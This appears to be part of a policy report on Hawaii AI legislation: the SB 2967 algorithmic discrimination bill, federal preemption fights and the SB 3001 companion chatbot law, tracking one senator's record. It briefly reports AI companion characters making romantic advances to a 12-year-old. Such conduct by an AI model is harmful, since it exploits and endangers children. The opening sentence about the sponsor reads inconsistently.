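Senate Bill 2967 gave people more rights against automated decisions than SB 59 did, but required fewer routine reports to the state. LegiList's *SB 2967* (2026) names Angus McKelvey as the bill's sponsor, but BillTrack50 (2026) counts four sponsors, so Lee's involvement is unconfirmed. The comparison below uses the bill text in Digital Democracy's *SB 2967* (2026).

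| | SB 59 | SB 2967 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | Larger businesses, data brokers and service providers | Any business using such a system in Hawaii, with some duties for vendors |
| Human review | Only after a person corrected the data | Any unfavorable decision, with exceptions such as fraud prevention |
| Reports to the state | Every year | Within 90 days of discovering discrimination or other serious harm |
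| Trade secrets | No specific protection | No duty to disclose them to consumers |
| Enforcement | Fines and private suits set out in the bill | Violations count as unfair or deceptive business practices |

The Honolulu applicant would have done better under SB 2967. She could have asked for a review by a person with the authority to overturn the refusal, even if all her information was correct. The couple with one flat would probably have had to comply too, and a written risk management program and a yearly impact assessment are a lot to ask of them.

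In *Testimony of the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs*, the department's enforcement attorney, Tolentino (2026), described a $2.275 million settlement in a Massachusetts federal court between renters and a national tenant screening company. The renters alleged that the company's algorithm unfairly rejected people with vouchers and disproportionately harmed Black and Hispanic applicants. The company agreed to limit its use of the algorithm unless an independent party validated it. The settlement is good evidence that the problem deserves serious attention, though it doesn't establish that the allegations were true. It also slightly supports the case against new legislation, because the renters won it under existing law.

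Lenders, insurers and debt buyers opposed the bill, mostly because federal law or state insurance regulators already covered them. The Mortgage Bankers Association of Hawaii called compliance impossible, arguing that lenders cannot explain a credit score because they do not know what goes into it. But the bill asked for the type of information used and the main factors, and the association also testified that lenders already have to give rejected applicants specific reasons. If lenders cannot explain the scores they rely on, that is an argument for the bill. The association's better point was that the bill might not cover mainland lenders who operate online, which would put local lenders at a disadvantage.

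Credit bureaus and background check companies asked for an exemption for anything done under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law on consumer reports. That law generally covers tenant screening reports, so the exemption could have removed much of the bill's protection for renters.

The Hawaii Senate Committee on Labor and Technology heard testimony on SB 2967 on 11 February 2026 and deferred the bill the same day. Lee was no longer the committee's vice chair. Its *Notice of Hearing* (2026) lists Brandon Elefante as chair and Rachele Lamosao as vice chair, and limits each witness to one minute.

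### A study of existing law

The legislature then asked the Civil Rights Commission whether Hawaii needed a new law. In March 2026 senators offered the request as both a Senate resolution and a concurrent resolution. In the Senate resolution, recorded in Digital Democracy's *SR 165* (2026), they asked whether the commission can already investigate and remedy discrimination by automated systems, and what evidence such cases would need. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved that version 5–0, and Lee was not among the five senators voting. Both chambers agreed to the concurrent resolution, which Digital Democracy's *SCR 184* (2026) records as adopted in final form on 27 April.

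Four representatives, including Alcos, voted against a House version of the proposal, according to Digital Democracy (2026). The commission's report is due on 31 December 2026, twenty days before the 2027 session opens. The study is worth having because SB 2967's opponents relied heavily on the claim that existing law was enough. It would have been more useful earlier, before the legislature let bills die in three sessions.

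### Proof beforehand or liability afterwards

Gabbard's bills would have required developers to prove their systems were safe before release, while Murdock preferred to make them pay for harm afterward. Existential risk is the best reason for requiring proof first. Liability works by compensating victims and deterring companies, and it does little of either if the harm kills everyone or costs far more than the company could pay.

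A Hawaii safety office would have been a poor defence against AI capable of threatening humanity. SB 2572 applied only to products deployed in Hawaii, and its office could regulate development only within the state. Such an AI system would be just as dangerous to people in Honolulu if it were built in California and never offered in Hawaii. The argument in the bill's opening pages therefore supports national or international regulation rather than a state office.

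That left the office with more ordinary harms, for which advance proof of safety is often too broad a requirement. A drug company can test a medicine against a particular illness, but a general-purpose chatbot has no fixed list of uses to test. The office might have approved almost nothing under a strict standard, while a lenient standard would have made the review a formality. Gabbard's bill told the office to concentrate on high-risk systems but required proof for every product. Dropping that requirement for low-risk products would have answered many of the objections.

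Liability depends on victims knowing what happened to them. A rejected tenant usually can't tell whether software made the decision, let alone whether it treats voucher holders unfairly. SB 59 and SB 2967 therefore combined liability with notices, testing and records, without requiring a licence first. This is the more sensible approach for housing, credit and jobs, where the harm is serious but a court can usually provide some remedy.

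The debt buyers' association wanted SB 2967 to bar all private lawsuits, predicting many frivolous claims that would be cheaper to settle than to fight. House Bill 2500 of 2026 would have made developers share liability with the businesses using their systems, according to BillTrack50 (2026), and LegiList's *HB 2500* (2026) lists it as failed too.

If the state alone could sue, enforcement would depend on offices that may not be ready for it. Tolentino told the committee that the consumer protection office had no technologist to help its lawyers understand how these systems reach decisions, and that it would struggle to hold companies accountable without one.

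## Whether states may regulate AI, and where Lee stands

Congress can override state AI laws by passing a federal law on the same subject, which is called federal preemption. Since 2025, members of Congress and President Donald Trump have tried several times to limit state regulation of AI, but Congress has not passed any of the proposals. Lee voted for a 2026 Hawaii law on companion chatbots that the broadest proposal would have blocked, but he has no known public position on preemption.

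### From a ten-year ban to the bills of December 2026

The first attempt to block state AI laws was in the 2025 federal budget bill. The House passed a version that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems." In June, 260 state lawmakers, almost evenly split between the parties, asked the Senate in a letter to remove the ban, according to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. Senators Blackburn and Cruz proposed cutting it to five years. The labor federation AFL-CIO (2025) called that compromise worse than the original and urged senators to strike the ban altogether. The Senate then rejected the ban 99 to 1.

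Preemption came up again in November 2025, when House Majority Leader Steve Scalise tried to add it to the annual defense bill. At least 280 state lawmakers objected, according to MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*. Members of Congress objected too, in a letter from the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) that also opposed a planned executive order threatening states' federal funding.

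On 11 December 2025, Trump issued an order that declared a national standard and threatened states' funding. The threat mattered more than the declaration because a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. Brian Schatz, a Democratic U.S. senator from Hawaii, later led a group of senators who introduced a bill to repeal the order, according to Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump’s AI Moratorium*. By then the administration had renewed its call for Congress to preempt state laws.

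A narrower proposal followed in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years. The draft drew a protest from 203 legislators in 42 states, according to *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026), from the Office of State Senator Michael Moore. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, praised the two sponsors but objected to overriding state laws, according to his office.

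By early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, and none would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Trahan, who co-wrote the June draft, is behind one of them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had circulated a confidential bill in Congress that would override some state laws. After Politico published the bill in October, Anthropic called its wording on overriding state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

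### Hawaii's chatbot law

Senate Bill 3001, which Governor Green signed on 14 July 2026, is a good test of what these proposals would do. Jarrett Keohokalole, a Democrat who chairs the Commerce and Consumer Protection Committee, led it in the Senate. In January he held a hearing and released transcripts of AI characters making romantic advances to a 12-year-old Hawaii girl, according to Civil Beat's *State Lawmakers Want To Protect Hawaiʻi Kids From AI Chatbots* (2026). He promised a bill based partly on an earlier one by Trish La Chica, and expected lawmakers to consider legislation defying Trump's order too.

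The final text of the Hawaii State Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026) applies to "AI companions", systems designed to simulate a lasting human relationship. If a reasonable person would think the companion was human, the company offering it must clearly tell users that it is AI.

The rules are stricter for users under 18. The company must always tell them they are talking to AI, with either a label that stays on screen or a notice at the start of each session and a reminder at least every hour. The reminder must also suggest taking a break. The company may not let the companion discourage a minor from leaving, and must take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images and sexual comments about the user's body. It must also provide tools for parents to manage screen time.

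Another rule bans giving minors points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals to keep them engaged. These rewards resemble the loot boxes covered by the 2018 video game bill that Lee co-sponsored, although loot boxes cost money.

These protections apply only if the company knows, or is reasonably certain, that the user is a minor. The legislature wanted to avoid making companies collect identity documents, which is sensible for privacy, but a 13-year-old who convincingly claims to be 20 will therefore get only the adult protections.

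The crisis rules protect adults as well. Companies must have a protocol for messages about suicide or self-harm, including reasonable efforts to refer the user to a hotline or similar service. They must use evidence-based methods to measure the risk, and may not present a companion as designed to provide professional mental health care. From 2028, they must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. The state can treat violations as unfair or deceptive business practices, but the law does not let users sue.

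After the bill passed, La Chica said it lacked the "broad carveouts" found in some other states' laws, according to Big Island Now's *Artificial Intelligence safety act passed by Hawaiʻi State Legislature*. The bill as introduced covered conversational AI in general and exempted voice assistants, among other products. The final version has no list of exemptions, but a system counts as a companion only if it remembers the user, asks unprompted emotional questions and keeps up a conversation about personal matters. An assistant that never asks such questions is probably outside the law. La Chica had wanted children to know that Alexa and Siri are not human, but the law probably doesn't require either product to tell them.

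Lee was not among the eight sponsors that BillTrack50 lists for SB 3001, and he sat on none of the three Senate committees that considered it. He voted for it on 10 March, when it passed a floor vote 25–0, according to the roll call on the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy (2026). Civil Beat's *SB 3001* (2026) reports that the final Senate vote on 6 May was also 25–0 with nobody excused, so he voted yes again.

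Green signed a second AI bill the same day. House Bill 2137 lets people sue over harmful, unauthorized digital imitations of their voice, face or performance, with damages of up to $25,000 per piece of content, according to the Hawaii Office of the Governor's *Gov. Green Signs Legislation to Support Kūpuna Care and Strengthen AI Protection* (2026). The announcement describes the bill as building on federal laws that already ban some deepfakes. It quotes Keohokalole and La Chica on the new laws, but not Lee.

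### Would SB 3001 survive preemption?

The 2025 moratorium would have made SB 3001 unenforceable, because a companion chatbot is an AI system. The June 2026 draft would probably have left most of the law in force, because SB 3001 regulates companies that offer companion chatbots to the public and exempts a model's developer from liability when someone else builds the chatbot.

A company that trains its own model might still have sued. It could have argued that the law regulates development because the company cannot reliably stop a companion from making sexual comments to minors without changing how it trains the model. The state lawmakers who opposed the draft expected this kind of case, and in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they predicted that the tech industry would use the provision against laws it was never meant to cover.

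SB 3001 faces a legal threat besides preemption. At a hearing on 10 February, witnesses warned the first Senate committees to consider the bill that a court might see it as an attempt to regulate speech, according to the Hawaii State Senate (2026). Eleven days earlier, a federal court had struck down Act 191 on constitutional grounds, so SB 3001 could face a similar challenge even if every preemption bill in Congress failed.

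### One national rule, or fifty

The best argument for preemption is that one state's rules affect people in other states. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and other business groups made this argument for the ten-year moratorium. Companies want to sell one product nationwide, so they build it to satisfy the states that regulate, and customers in states that chose not to regulate get the restricted version too.

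SB 3001's break reminder is a small example. The Senate committees changed the interval from one hour to three, in amendments partly meant to align the bill with other states' laws, but the final version went back to one hour. A company that relies on reminders and wants one nationwide setting would have to interrupt teenagers in Ohio every hour to meet Hawaii's requirement.

Compliance costs are also harder on small companies. Americans for Prosperity (2026), which supports temporary preemption, argues that large firms may absorb the cost of inconsistent state laws but startups cannot. SB 3001 has no exemption for small operators, so two people running a companion app would need a crisis protocol, an evidence-based way to measure suicide risk and an annual report. Google, which can afford to comply, supported the bill. La Chica told Blair, Civil Beat's politics editor, that Google had lobbied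 against her earlier chatbot bill.

But counting bills overstates the patchwork, because most bills never become law. The Chamber's letter cited more than 1,000 state and local AI bills in 2025, and Fukumoto (2026) reports in *We Can And Should Do Better Next Session On AI* that legislators introduced 1,263 in 2026. The Council of State Governments, an association that studies state policy, counted about 23 AI bills in Hawaii in 2025, and Blair reports that none of them passed that year. States also copy one another. Fukumoto counts SB 3001 among at least six similar laws, and a company that meets the strictest version of a rule like the break reminder will usually meet the rest.

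Opponents of preemption mainly argue that Congress has offered nothing to replace the state laws. In *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, an open letter published by the privacy association IAPP, state legislators point out that the last major federal data privacy law dates from 1998. The signers of the June 2026 letter objected that the Great American AI Act would override state laws on model development without replacing them with a federal framework. Their examples were laws on models trained on child abuse material and on AI that discriminates against workers or homebuyers.

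Hawaii's timetable supports them. Keohokalole released the transcripts in January, and the law was in force by mid-July. If the 2025 moratorium had passed, the state would have had to wait until Congress acted or until 2035.

The business groups' argument is a good reason for Congress to write a national rule on companion chatbots, but a much weaker reason to suspend state rules before that rule exists. Having no rules would make compliance easier for companies but would do nothing to protect a 12-year-old. The case for national control is stronger for the development of the most powerful models, since a developer trains a model once and people everywhere use it. The June draft's division between what states may and may not regulate was therefore reasonable, but the draft should have included federal rules where it barred state ones.

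### Lee's record in the dispute

Lee did not sign the June 2026 letter, whose only Hawaii signers were La Chica and Representative Garner Shimizu. Lee also did not sign the IAPP letter, which is undated but was probably written in late 2024. That letter came from legislators linked to the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, in which lawmakers from different states develop model AI bills. The letter's Hawaii signers were Representatives Greggor Ilagan and Kanani Souza.

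Lee's missing signature on the 2026 letter is very weak evidence that he favors preemption. Only two of Hawaii's 76 legislators signed it, neither of them a senator, and even Keohokalole did not. Signing would not have proved much about Lee's views on particular laws either. Shimizu voted for SB 3001 "with reservations" in April and two months later defended the states' power to pass AI laws.

Other Hawaii politicians' positions have been clearer. After Trump's order, Blair interviewed Representative Andrew Garrett, who said that Hawaii "shouldn't wait on Washington to decide how AI is used here". Rhoads was unsure whether the order would prompt his colleagues to act and said he had not seen much public demand for AI legislation. Blair's article does not mention Lee.

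Lee is also absent from accounts of two recent meetings on AI policy. At the National Conference of State Legislatures' 2026 summit in Chicago, lawmakers from Connecticut and Utah argued that states can respond quickly to AI's effects on jobs, according to Pluribus News' *Lawmakers tout states’ agility in responding to AI’s effects on labor market* (2026). Brandon Elefante and Ilagan led a briefing on AI at the Hawaii State Capitol on 25 November, according to Maui Now's *Legislative briefing focuses on responsible AI policy* (2026). They chair the two committees that held the briefing, and Lee is no longer a member of the Senate committee, Labor and Technology.

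Lee's votes for SB 3001 are the closest he has come to taking a position on whether states may regulate AI. He cast the first one three months after Trump's order, so he was at least willing to pass a state AI law that the president might oppose. But every other senator voted the same way, and the bill was meant to protect children from manipulative chatbots, so the votes are weak evidence of his views on federalism.

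### Asking Congress to act is not asking for preemption

Lee's 2023 resolution requesting a discussion in Congress is consistent with defending state laws, because Congress can regulate something without stopping states from going further. For example, employers everywhere must pay at least the federal minimum wage, and Hawaii requires more. Preemption is a separate decision to make the federal rule the limit, or to block state rules without replacing them, and the resolution did not ask for either.

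Schatz holds both positions openly. He wants to repeal Trump's order, and on the day Trump issued it, he said states "must be allowed to act in the public interest in the meantime". In autumn 2026 he also tried to force a Senate vote on a bill that would create a federal AI safety board and make companies share new models with the government before release, according to Grube's *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (2026).

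The resolution comes closest to the case for preemption in its call for "universal" safety guidelines. Guidelines can apply to everyone and still leave room for stricter state laws, though the phrase could be read as a wish for one national rule. Lee does not seem to have thought that only Congress should regulate AI, since he co-introduced Hawaii's bill on algorithmic discrimination less than two years later.
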